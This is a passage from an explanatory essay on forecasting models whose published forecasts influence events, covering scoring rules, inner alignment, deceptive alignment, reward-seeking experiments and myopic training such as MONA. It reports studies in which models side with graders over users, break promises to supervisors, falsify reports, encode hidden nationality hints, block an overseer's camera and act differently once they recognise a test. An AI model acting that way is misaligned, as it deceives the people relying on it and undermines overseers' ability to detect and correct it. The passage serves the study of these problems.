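| Exploration rate | 1 trial | 10 trials | 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 4,000,000 |

About ten trials are enough to correct the principal's choice in the example. With a learning rate of 0.01, they raise the forecast for action 1 from 0.20 to just above 0.25 on average. The principal then takes action 1 by default, and nearly every later decision improves the forecast for that action.

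An action that really is second best gets no such help. If the alternative succeeded 60% of the time, action 1 would never become the default, and all the evidence about it would have to come from exploration. It takes about 400 trials to estimate a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points, at two standard errors. At an exploration rate of 0.01%, those trials would require about four million decisions of the same kind. A network can reduce that number by learning from other actions, but only if they really are similar.

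Whether the trials are worth running depends on what the actions do. Once the model has learned that action 1 is better, trying action 2 in 1% of decisions loses the principal one success in every 400 decisions, which is a small loss for accurate forecasts of both actions. If action 2 might bankrupt the principal, even one trial could be too many, and a lower rate only delays that trial. Hudson points out that, in general, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

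When trials are easy to run, the randomisation theorem suits trained models well, because giving every action a real chance of being taken provides both the incentive an expert needs and the data a learner needs. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that learn from strictly proper decision scoring rules. They report that the rules allowed the agents to learn to solve a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees some information about the situation, takes one of several actions and observes only that action's reward.

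Scoring against the principal's own evidence can help a trained model more than it helps the expert, because every forecast then receives a score in every round, including forecasts for actions the principal never takes. The forecast of 0.20 for action 1 would move towards 0.50 without anyone trying the action. But the model would also learn any biases in the evidence. If the principal's evidence about action 1 came from the old records of hard cases, training would reinforce the mistake.

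### Forecasts made after training

After training ends, a model's forecasts usually do not affect its weights, whichever action the principal takes. When scoring stops, the model still computes forecasts from new questions as it did before, whereas an expert who expects no payment becomes indifferent between reports. The accuracy of the model's forecasts depends entirely on how well what it learned generalises.

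A model that has read about thousands of similar decisions might generalise well enough to forecast the result of an untried action more accurately than a principal could after trying it a few times. An oracle that developers score only when nobody reads its answer also depends on generalisation, because developers never score the answers people use.

Further training on deployment results may not help. If principals follow the model's forecasts, the new records mostly describe actions that already had the best forecasts. In the example, retraining on them would make the forecast for action 2 more precise and leave the forecast for action 1 at 0.20. Developers would have to add records of action 1 from principals who ignored the model, and know why those principals chose it. Otherwise the new records could have the same bias as the original ones, in which action 1 looked poor because principals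 had saved it for hard cases.

Developers can test how well a model generalises by taking some actions at random after training and comparing the results with its forecasts. Checking a forecast near one half to within five percentage points takes about 400 trials, as many as estimating the probability directly would. Developers cannot run this test on actions that are too dangerous to try.

Without such a test, two very different models get the same score if their forecasts agree for every action that principals took in training. One might have learned to work out what would follow from each action, and the other to give low forecasts to whatever past principals avoided. If asked about action 1 in a case described as easy, the first might forecast 0.80 and the second 0.20.

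## What the trained model has learned to aim at

Models with the same training record can also differ in how they treat their own influence. In the worked example, publishing a forecast p gives the event a probability of 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7). Suppose the probability is 0.60 if nobody publishes a forecast. A developer trains a model on a long record of such events from before anyone published forecasts, in which 60% of the events happened. The newspaper then begins to print the model's answers. The table shows three rules the model could have learned.

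| Learned rule | Answer on historical questions | Answer once published | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one's own influence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.775 |
| Report a fixed point | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.790 |
| Maximise the expected score | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.795 |

On the historical record, the response function is flat at 0.60, so 0.60 is both its only fixed point and the report with the highest expected score. The three rules give the same answers and have the same losses, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

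A model can use the last two rules to reach 0.70 or 0.80 only if it has information that the newspaper will print its answer and some information about how readers will react. A score-maximiser without that information would also answer 0.60, so we can't tell from an answer of 0.60 what a model aims at.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) named this kind of problem inner alignment. The question is whether the goal a trained model pursues, if it has one, matches the objective its developers trained it on. In a well-known failure, a video-game agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

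Inner alignment can be as undesirable in a forecaster as inner misalignment. A model that had adopted the scoring rule as its goal would be inner-aligned in the literal sense, and it would announce 0.80. The theorems about the expert assume this goal, but a newspaper that wants accurate forecasts should hope the model has learned a different one.

It also matters which score the model aims at, since the published answer may not be scored at all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that minimises its training loss by predicting what the training data would contain if its current question came from training. If all the training questions were historical, such an agent might answer 0.60 even when the newspaper publishes its answer. To reach 0.80, a model has to aim at a score computed from what happens after publication.

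### The case for treating the score as the goal

The 2019 paper argued that training can produce a model that searches among options and picks the one that does best by some internal standard. Search is a compact way to handle many different problems, so training might produce it before producing a separate solution to each. Hudson lists learned search as one way a forecaster could come to exploit its influence. If the internal standard is the expected score and the options are possible forecasts, the model is the score-maximising expert that the theorems describe.

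On historical questions, however, this search achieves nothing. The model must first estimate the probability of the event, then compare possible reports by their expected scores, and the comparison always returns the original estimate. The extra step doesn't improve the score, so nothing in training favours adding it. A stronger version of the argument is that the model needs some of the machinery for search anyway. To predict text by people, who plan, it has to represent planning, and Hubinger and his co-authors worry that further training could lead the model to use this machinery to choose its own outputs. A model that reasons in writing could also work out which number would score best.

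Hudson argues more generally that any process that selects for good predictors also selects for agents that imitate good predictors. A model that pursues a high score passes every test that an honest estimator passes, as long as its forecasts have no influence. Hudson regards deliberate score-maximisers as the most likely and most dangerous source of manipulative forecasts, and designs scoring rules with them in mind. The argument establishes that selection would not remove such agents, but not how often training produces them.

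Developers can also assume, as a precaution, that a model aims to maximise its score, because they probably lose little if it turns out to be a harmless estimator. But a score-maximiser isn't the worst case. A model whose own goal was to make the event happen would announce 1.00 and raise the probability to 0.775. Its expected score would be lower than with either the honest report or the expert's, but after training a lower score would not affect its goal, so no scoring rule would deter it.

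### The case against

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward changes a model during training but doesn't automatically become the model's goal. A good score strengthens whatever computation produced the answer, even if that computation didn't represent the score. The program that outputs a single number for the chance of rain learned to answer 0.7 without representing the score.

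Turner later argued with Hubinger about the common assumption that training will tend to find an algorithm that reasons about its own training, because such an algorithm would achieve a very low loss. Turner objected that training doesn't minimise loss so strictly. Developers often stop it early. A small network trained to copy a larger network's output probabilities can also reach a much lower loss than the same small network trained directly, so direct training must have missed better weights.

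Hubinger replied that training selects for algorithms that get a low loss, whether or not they reason about loss, and that an aligned model need not reason about training. He assumes that future models will perform well, then asks which kind of model training would find most easily. Turner denied that anyone understands training well enough to justify this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report on deceptive AI prompted the exchange, treats the strength of the pressure towards low loss as an open variable, which he calls slack.

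The worked example supports Turner on one point. When ordinary gradient descent trains a model on its own published forecasts, the model settles at 0.70 although 0.80 has a lower expected loss. The dispute matters less for the model trained on history, because the three rules have the same loss. Even if training always reached the lowest possible loss, the model could learn any of the three, depending on which is easiest to learn.

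If we only count the steps involved, training seems most likely to produce a predictor that ignores its own influence, because it only has to estimate the event. A predictor that reports a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after readers respond to it, must also estimate that response. A score-maximiser needs both estimates, the scoring rule and a search for the forecast that scores best. But a model that is good at predicting the world may have learned that published forecasts, including those by systems like itself, affect events. It could then arrive at a fixed point without searching for one.

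*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, describes an oracle that has an accurate picture of the world, including the computer that will issue the forecast, but doesn't recognise that computer as itself. To predict the event, the oracle must predict what the computer will announce, and the computer is in turn predicting what an identical computer will announce. If the chain ends in a guess of 0.60, one layer of this reasoning gives 0.675, two give 0.694 and three give 0.698. The answers approach 0.70, although nothing in the process compares scores or aims for consistency.

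Several oracles can produce the same effect even if each ignores its own influence. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own such oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its answer but accounts for people reading the other's, so each adjusts to the other until the two answers converge on a fixed point.

An oracle that arrives at a fixed point in this way is honest, and it hasn't chosen the outcome to serve a goal. It could still do harm. In the bank-run example, a chain that starts from a guess of 70% leads up to the fixed point at 90%.

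### Is prediction an easy goal to instil?

Hubinger and colleagues claim that prediction poses the easiest inner alignment problem of any approach they know of that could be both safe and competitive. Their main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and predicts well during training only so that training will not change that goal.

There are two proposed ways a deceptive model could arise. In the first, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal early in training, then comes to understand the training objective before its own goals match the intended one. From then on, it benefits from pretending to have the intended goal. In the second, training favours the simplest model that performs well, and a simple long-term goal combined with the reasoning "do well in training for now" is simpler than the goal the developers intended. Both require the intended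 goal to be complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that understands the world, but "minimise the prediction error" is almost trivial to specify once the model can predict, so a deceptive model would have little or no advantage in simplicity over a model with that goal.

They add two lesser reasons. Learning to predict text gives a model only a weak incentive to understand its own situation, which it would need to do to deceive anyone. The training objective also concerns one prediction at a time, whereas deception is useful only to a model with goals about the future.

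The most serious objection comes from the same paper. A predictor has to represent what it is predicting, which the paper compares to representing where a camera points. For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which text reaches the internet and then the training set, and the model needs some representation of how that process extends to situations outside its training data. A deceptive model could skip this and work out, case by case, which answer would serve it best. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping the data collection as simple as possible to reduce this advantage.

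The running example has its own version of the camera problem. "Predict whether the event happens" is a simple goal, but it could refer to a world where nobody reads the forecast or to one where the newspaper prints it. If the newspaper prints it, the goal also doesn't specify whether the model should treat its answer as given or as something to choose. These three readings correspond to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The simplicity of prediction is a reason to expect fewer hidden goals, but it doesn't favour any of the three rules.

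Fine-tuning raises a further doubt. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning leaves a predictive model intact and only narrows what it predicts. It could instead remove the prediction and keep the planning. To reduce this risk, they propose mixing ordinary pretraining into the later stages of training, or penalising the model for moving too far from its original outputs. Since they wrote in January 2023, developers have trained forecasters mainly by reinforcement learning, so this doubt applies to most current forecasters.

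### Predictors designed to have no goal

Another approach is to build a predictor that has no preferences about outcomes. The most developed version is Scientist AI, proposed by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by LawZero, the non-profit behind the project, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and proposes increasing only intelligence.

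Bengio and colleagues rely on two methods to keep goals out of the model, one of which changes the training data. The system trains on the statement that a certain person said "the bank is safe" on a certain date, rather than on the sentence alone, and treats whether the bank is safe as an unknown that might explain the remark. The network should then learn to explain what people say rather than continue their sentences, and Bengio and colleagues hope this will prevent it from absorbing human drives such as self-preservation.

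The other method is to require that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions of a model by their accuracy in use.

In the running example, historical training already satisfies the restriction, but the three rules still fit the data equally well. The design distinguishes them by how it questions the predictor. Separate software asks how likely the event would be if the newspaper published 0.60, 0.70 or 0.80, and the correct answers are 0.675, 0.70 and 0.725 respectively. The software then publishes 0.70, the only figure that equals the probability that would result from publishing it. If there are several such fixed points, the software chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.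 The predictor never chooses which figure to publish, so it could bring about an announcement of 0.80 only by giving a false answer about what that announcement would cause. However, the historical record contains no published forecasts against which to check these answers, so their accuracy depends on generalisation.

For larger dangers, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind a filter that blocks risky outputs. They group possible predictors by training loss. The probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could make them more common within a group. If one predictor in a million were dangerous in each group and training made these at most a thousand times more common, the probability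 would be at most 0.1%.

They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training wouldn't raise the share much because nothing in training rewards harm. This is their answer to the worry that a goal-directed search could form inside the network by accident. The argument doesn't cover a forecaster that shifts a single answer from 0.70 to 0.80, because the bound concerns harms that take either many wrong answers or very large errors.

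Before this work appeared, Hudson wrote that a system with beliefs and no goals was a fine idea in principle, but that nobody knew whether such systems were possible, let alone how to produce one. Bengio and colleagues now have a detailed answer to whether they are possible. How to produce one is still unclear, because they specify what rewriting the data must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words.

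The project has meanwhile moved closer to agents. *AI Safety* (September 2026) describes the predictor as a supervisor. When an agent proposes, say, to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the probability of various harms, and the system allows the action only if those probabilities are low enough. Bengio said in a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the predictor could itself be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to the episode's summary, critics think the approach would be less solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter.

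Heitzig would remove the remaining choice among fixed points by having the oracle report a range, calculated by a rule set in advance. Under a mild condition on how readers respond, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. In the running example, that is 60% to 70%. He rejects the simpler remedy of asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because anyone reading the answer knows that this condition is false. In the example, that remedy yields 60%, but the event would happen 67.5% of the time if readers relied on it. A developer would still have to establish that the trained network follows Heitzig's rule.

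### Do trained models pursue their grading?

The best evidence on whether a score becomes a goal comes from coding agents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader, the automated process that scores outputs in reinforcement learning, rewards.

The experiment fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts to change what they believed about the grader. One copy learned that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the second copy learned the reverse. The prompt did not state these preferences because a capable model might have recognised that as a test. If each copy adopts the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

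Both halves of the contrast are necessary because, in early trials, models taught only one party's preference tended to assume that everyone else shared it. The researchers also checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

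They then examined four checkpoints from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between users, leadership and European law changed much less, so later models absorbing the documents better doesn't fully explain the trend. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

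Another test put honesty in conflict with completing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool that the task required. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

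The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents mainly showed how easily a belief about the grader could make it behave well. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. On one coding-style choice, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

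Evidence from inside the networks supports this. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 lowered the reward it earned in training, so the representation affected the model's behaviour.

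These findings count against Turner's essay if it is read as making the strong claim that models trained by reinforcement would rarely represent their reward at all. They are compatible with the essay's account of the mechanism, because the tendency developed gradually and varied between tasks and models. The experiments also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to another goal.

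### From coding agents to forecasters

A coding grader may pass a program that only appears to work, and a model that learns how the grader judges programs can then score higher than one that simply does the task. A forecaster scored with the Brier rule on settled events has no such opportunity, so training gives it little incentive to model the grader.

Even a model that knows about the grader will answer 0.80 only if it also knows that its forecast will be published, knows how readers will respond, and expects someone to score the result. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and note that a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

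Developers often build forecasters from models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could carry over from that training to forecasting. It would be hard to notice while forecasts had no influence on the events they predict, because the model would give the same honest answers with or without it.

The fine-tuning method could detect this habit directly. One copy of a forecaster would learn that its grader scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, while readers want calibrated forecasts. A second copy would learn the reverse. The first copy's grader rewards certainty, so if the model aims for a high grade, that copy would give much more extreme forecasts than the second. The test could use only past events, and nobody would need to publish anything.

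### A publication test

A more direct test is to publish a model's forecasts on many similar questions and compare them with the outcomes. In the running example, the test has to distinguish a score-maximiser's forecast of 0.80 from the 72.5% rate at which the event then happens. The number of cases needed to detect that gap, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

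(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.725 × 0.275 / 0.075² ≈ 280

The gap alone doesn't show that the model is acting strategically, because an overconfident model could produce the same figures. The experimenter therefore needs a control group of forecasts that stay sealed until the outcome is known, and must tell the model in advance which forecasts will be sealed.

Varying the influence also helps, because a score-maximiser exaggerates less when its influence is weaker, and not at all when the fixed point is one half. The last column of the table uses events that happen 40% of the time without a forecast and have their fixed point at 0.50, with the same slope as before. Each cell gives the forecast, followed by how often the event then happens.

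| Forecaster | Sealed | Published | Published, fixed point at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.60, 0.600 | 0.60, 0.675 | 0.40, 0.475 |
| Reports a fixed point | 0.60, 0.600 | 0.70, 0.700 | 0.50, 0.500 |
| Maximises its score | 0.60, 0.600 | 0.80, 0.725 | 0.50, 0.500 |
| Is overconfident everywhere | 0.80, 0.600 | 0.80, 0.725 | 0.20, 0.425 |
| Overrates its influence | 0.60, 0.600 | 0.80, 0.725 | 0.60, 0.525 |

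The overconfident forecaster triples every probability's distance from one half, and about 50 sealed forecasts would be enough to detect this. The forecaster in the last row aims to report a fixed point but treats publication as moving events 1.6 times as far as it does. It looks exactly like a score-maximiser in the first two columns, and only the events with a fixed point at one half distinguish the two.

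The test needs many cases when forecasts only weakly influence the event. If the newspaper's forecasts had half their usual effect, a score-maximiser would announce 0.67 and the event would happen about 65% of the time. An experimenter would need about 4,100 cases to detect that gap. However, the fall in the forecast from 0.80 to 0.67 would be visible at once, and overconfidence alone would not explain it.

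Hudson and Treutlein point out that when a forecast is sealed, people who want an answer will ask the same question again in other words, and if the newspaper prints the second answer, the event is no longer free of influence. The experimenter should therefore seal every forecast about a given event. Published forecasts from other models could also contaminate the comparison if those models reason in similar ways.

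Nobody appears to have published such a test on a language model. Hudson's toy experiments with a simulated principal used small networks. Simulated readers would make the test cheap to run on a language model and let the experimenter set the response function instead of estimating it.

They would also make the test easier to recognise. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. A score-maximiser that recognised the publication test could answer 0.70 in the test and 0.80 in the newspaper. Records from ordinary use would be harder to game, provided some forecasts had stayed unpublished for reasons unrelated to the events and the model had known which ones.

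## How far ahead a trained predictor optimises

The publication test treats each forecast separately. A model that cared about several scores could also use one forecast to make the next question easier. An optimiser is myopic if it pursues the current score and ignores its effects on later ones, but "current" can refer to three scales:

- Within one forecast, a myopic model fits its number to the event's probability and ignores how the number changes that probability.
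- Across the steps of an episode (a stretch of activity that training treats as a unit), it ignores how the present step affects the scores of later steps.
- Across episodes, it ignores effects on later episodes, including how training will change its own weights.

The expert in the theorems exploits its influence within one forecast, but it is myopic at the other two scales because it maximises only one score.

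### Two questions in a row

On Monday, a newspaper asks a model whether a bank's accounts, which are already closed, will show a loss. The probability of a loss is 0.70, and no forecast can change it. On Tuesday, the newspaper asks whether the bank's share price will fall. If Monday's forecast was gloomy, readers sell their shares. After a Monday forecast of p, the price therefore falls with probability 0.65 + 0.5(p − 0.70). The newspaper keeps Tuesday's forecast sealed, and the model makes it honestly.

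| Monday's forecast | Monday's expected score | Probability of a fall | Tuesday's expected score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7900 | 0.65 | 0.7725 | 1.5625 |
| 0.80 | 0.7800 | 0.70 | 0.7900 | 1.5700 |
| 0.90 | 0.7500 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 1.5625 |

Announcing 0.80 on Monday gives the highest total score, lowering Monday's score by 0.01 and raising Tuesday's by 0.0175. Tuesday's forecasts remain perfectly calibrated, so the exaggeration appears only in Monday's record, where events forecast at 80% happen 70% of the time.

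Ordinary gradient descent holds both outcomes fixed and takes Monday's forecast to 0.70. With REINFORCE, the result depends on which scores the program credits to Monday's forecast. If it credits only Monday's score, training also ends at 0.70, but if it credits the total, training ends at 0.80. Many programs multiply later scores by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and Monday's forecast then settles at

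0.70 + 0.15γ / (2 − 0.5γ)

which is about 0.74 for γ = 0.5. An outer loop that selects whole models by their two-day totals, as population-based training can, favours 0.80 even if each model learns from one day at a time.

### Optimising some variables and not others

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) describes such cases in general. An optimiser with partial agency adjusts some variables and takes others as given, even though its choices affect those too. The main example is belief. When a belief doesn't match the world, we normally change the belief, although changing the world would improve the match just as well. On this account, stop-gradients and short horizons both make an optimiser ignore some of the ways its choices affect its score.

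A forecaster that used every channel would get a better total score, but Demski argues that training may not find it, because each update credits the network only for the current forecast. Suppose some part of a network raises Monday's forecast to 0.80, which makes that forecast worse but Tuesday's question easier. Monday's update weakens that part. Tuesday's update strengthens whatever produced Tuesday's good forecast, which may be a different part. Demski compares such parts to parasites, since they benefit from the manipulation without bearing the loss on Monday's forecast. Reinforcement learning over an episode works differently because the program explicitly credits earlier outputs with later scores.

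The argument has an exception when the same part of the network produces both the exaggeration and the good forecast that follows. Tuesday's update can then strengthen the exaggeration by accident. Demski considers this situation fragile, because other parts can usually make the good forecast too. But such accidents can last, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, where some Q-learners kept cooperating with their future selves even though they counted only current rewards.

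### Why myopic training may not produce a myopic model

*Open Problems in Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and warns that the first doesn't guarantee the second. On historical questions, Monday's forecast never affected Tuesday's event, so a model that maximises its two-day total gives the same answers as a myopic one and has the same loss. The previous section left three rules open for the same reason.

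Live training that credits each forecast only with its own score penalises the two-day maximiser by 0.01 every Monday. The maximiser could still survive training by detecting it and announcing 0.70 until it ended. Deceptive alignment has this structure, because the model gives up something now for a benefit later. A model that optimised only the current score would gain nothing from this trade, but a short horizon in the training program doesn't show that the model has one.

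The parasite argument gives little reassurance here. Demski points out that if a network contains an optimiser with its own goal, most of the credit may go to that one structure. Few other parts of the network would be able to exploit its strategy and so displace it.

### Computing in advance for later tokens

In a language model, each token is a step, and training on existing text is only partly myopic. A transformer, the standard design for such models, computes a stack of internal vectors called hidden states at every position in the text. Attention lets later positions use information from earlier ones, so training to reduce the loss on a later token can improve the computation at an earlier position.

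Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write this as a sum. If ℓᵢ is the loss on the prediction made at position i, and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at that position, the gradient is proportional to

Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ ∇ℓⱼ), with each ∇ taken with respect to θᵢ

The first term improves the prediction at position i, and the inner sum prepares information for later predictions.

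Neither term rewards the model for making the text easier to predict. If the text reads "an accountant" and the model predicts "a", the loss penalises it, but the program still supplies "an" before the next prediction. The model's prediction never enters the text, so the model can improve later predictions only through its hidden states.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much models use this opportunity. They compared two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something useless for the current prediction because it will help with a later one. In "breadcrumbs", the information that helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. To distinguish them, they trained myopic transformers, in which the loss at one position cannot change the hidden states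 computed at earlier positions. The myopia gap is how much worse such a model predicts than an ordinary one.

The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching, which means computing values before they are needed. Each position receives a random number x and the result of a biased coin toss. On heads, the right answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is the current x. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute sin(10x) as each number arrived. They did so even when heads came up only 1% of the time, which leaves about a 90% chance that no later position will use a given value. Their normalised losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, while those of the myopic models ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

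Natural text produced a much smaller gap. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 4.6 million short passages.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that took its hidden states for earlier tokens from the trained ordinary model and could devote all its computation to the current token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02. In the Pythia family, the gap between the myopic and ordinary models grew with size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. That comparison is less clean because the runs started from weights already trained in the ordinary way.

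In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a larger gap in a different setting. Their tiny models, trained on children's stories, had losses of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. The gap may be larger partly because their version of myopic training also stops later losses from training the weights that prepare information for attention, whereas Wu and colleagues let that signal through. Myopic training left simple grammar almost unchanged, so the missing computation probably concerned higher-level properties of the stories.

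Rofin and colleagues also identified a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position will also run at others where it has no immediate use. Finding such a computation therefore doesn't show that the model computes it for later use. In Gemma 2, a larger model, the features that most influenced later predictions, relative to the next one, contributed less than other features to reading upcoming tokens from the hidden states. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of why those tokens can be read.

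Monea and colleagues tested whether the two jobs compete by giving each its own stream of computation. At 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410, so separating the jobs accounts for only about 0.02 of the improvement. The gain from separation was about 0.02 at all five model sizes.

### Do models plan their own text?

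Preparing information is a weaker ability than choosing words to suit a later goal. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to write both a later word and a context that suits that word. For instance, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing its internal features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an".

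Planning over a whole line of verse was much weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models often ended the second line with the new rhyme. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line and the final word from each couplet and asked the model to complete the rest. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it had already made that rhyme more likely.

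However, a model can rhyme without storing a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break in the largest models of three families. When they replaced those states with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The others kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with. Maar and colleagues had intervened at whichever position worked best, often that same word, so the two sets of results are compatible.

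How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on next-token prediction encoded mainly the next few tokens in grammar tasks, but encoded tokens further ahead in path-finding tasks. Planning ahead does not make these models manipulative forecasters, because they learned to prepare for text they could not change.

### What reinforcement learning over whole responses changes

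In the reinforcement learning that usually follows next-token training, as *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) notes, the model learns from text it has written itself. The objective, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out, is the expected reward R(y) of a whole response y, so the REINFORCE update becomes

R(y) Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | earlier tokens)

Reinforcement learning multiplies every token's term in the gradient by the same reward, so a sentence of reasoning near the start gets credit if it leads to a good forecast at the end. The model must also continue from its own earlier tokens. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan, because if it writes "a" where it needed "an", no training text supplies the right word.

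If a model plans better after reinforcement learning, the longer horizon may not be the cause. The theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training mainly to exploration, since the model tries sequences that the training examples don't contain.

Training rewards a forecaster for looking ahead only as far as the end of the scored episode. If each response answers one question and earns one Brier score, training rewards foresight within the response but not across questions. If an agent instead makes both Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts and is scored on their total, it has an incentive to announce 0.80.

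### Keeping reinforcement learning short-sighted

The most developed remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*), from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). It rewards each step only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The overseer must judge the step without seeing its real consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates one. They tested this in three settings.

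In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was scored on those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them but failed better tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality. With MONA, its score was about the best possible without using nationality, and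 changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

In the third, an agent on a small grid could block a camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. It did so when trained with a long horizon, but not when trained with a horizon of one step.

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its approval. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as approval. The hidden hints returned because the frozen copy also responded to tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, discusses intermediate cases, where making approval depend more on outcomes may bring MONA closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

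MONA also reduces performance. AlphaGo would have had difficulty learning its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol under MONA, because experts initially thought the move was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, and they warn that a model may still pursue long-term schemes that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage.

A pure forecaster would probably lose little if Monday's forecast were credited only with Monday's score and approval were left out. It would forecast 0.70, and the newspaper has no use for the extra total score that 0.80 would earn. A forecaster that searches the web would lose more, because a search improves the score only later and an overseer would have to judge whether it looked useful. Using Tuesday's actual score as approval for Monday's forecast would restore the incentive to exaggerate.

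MONA also doesn't address influence within one forecast, because exaggeration there pays off in a single step.

### Causal and evidential forecasters

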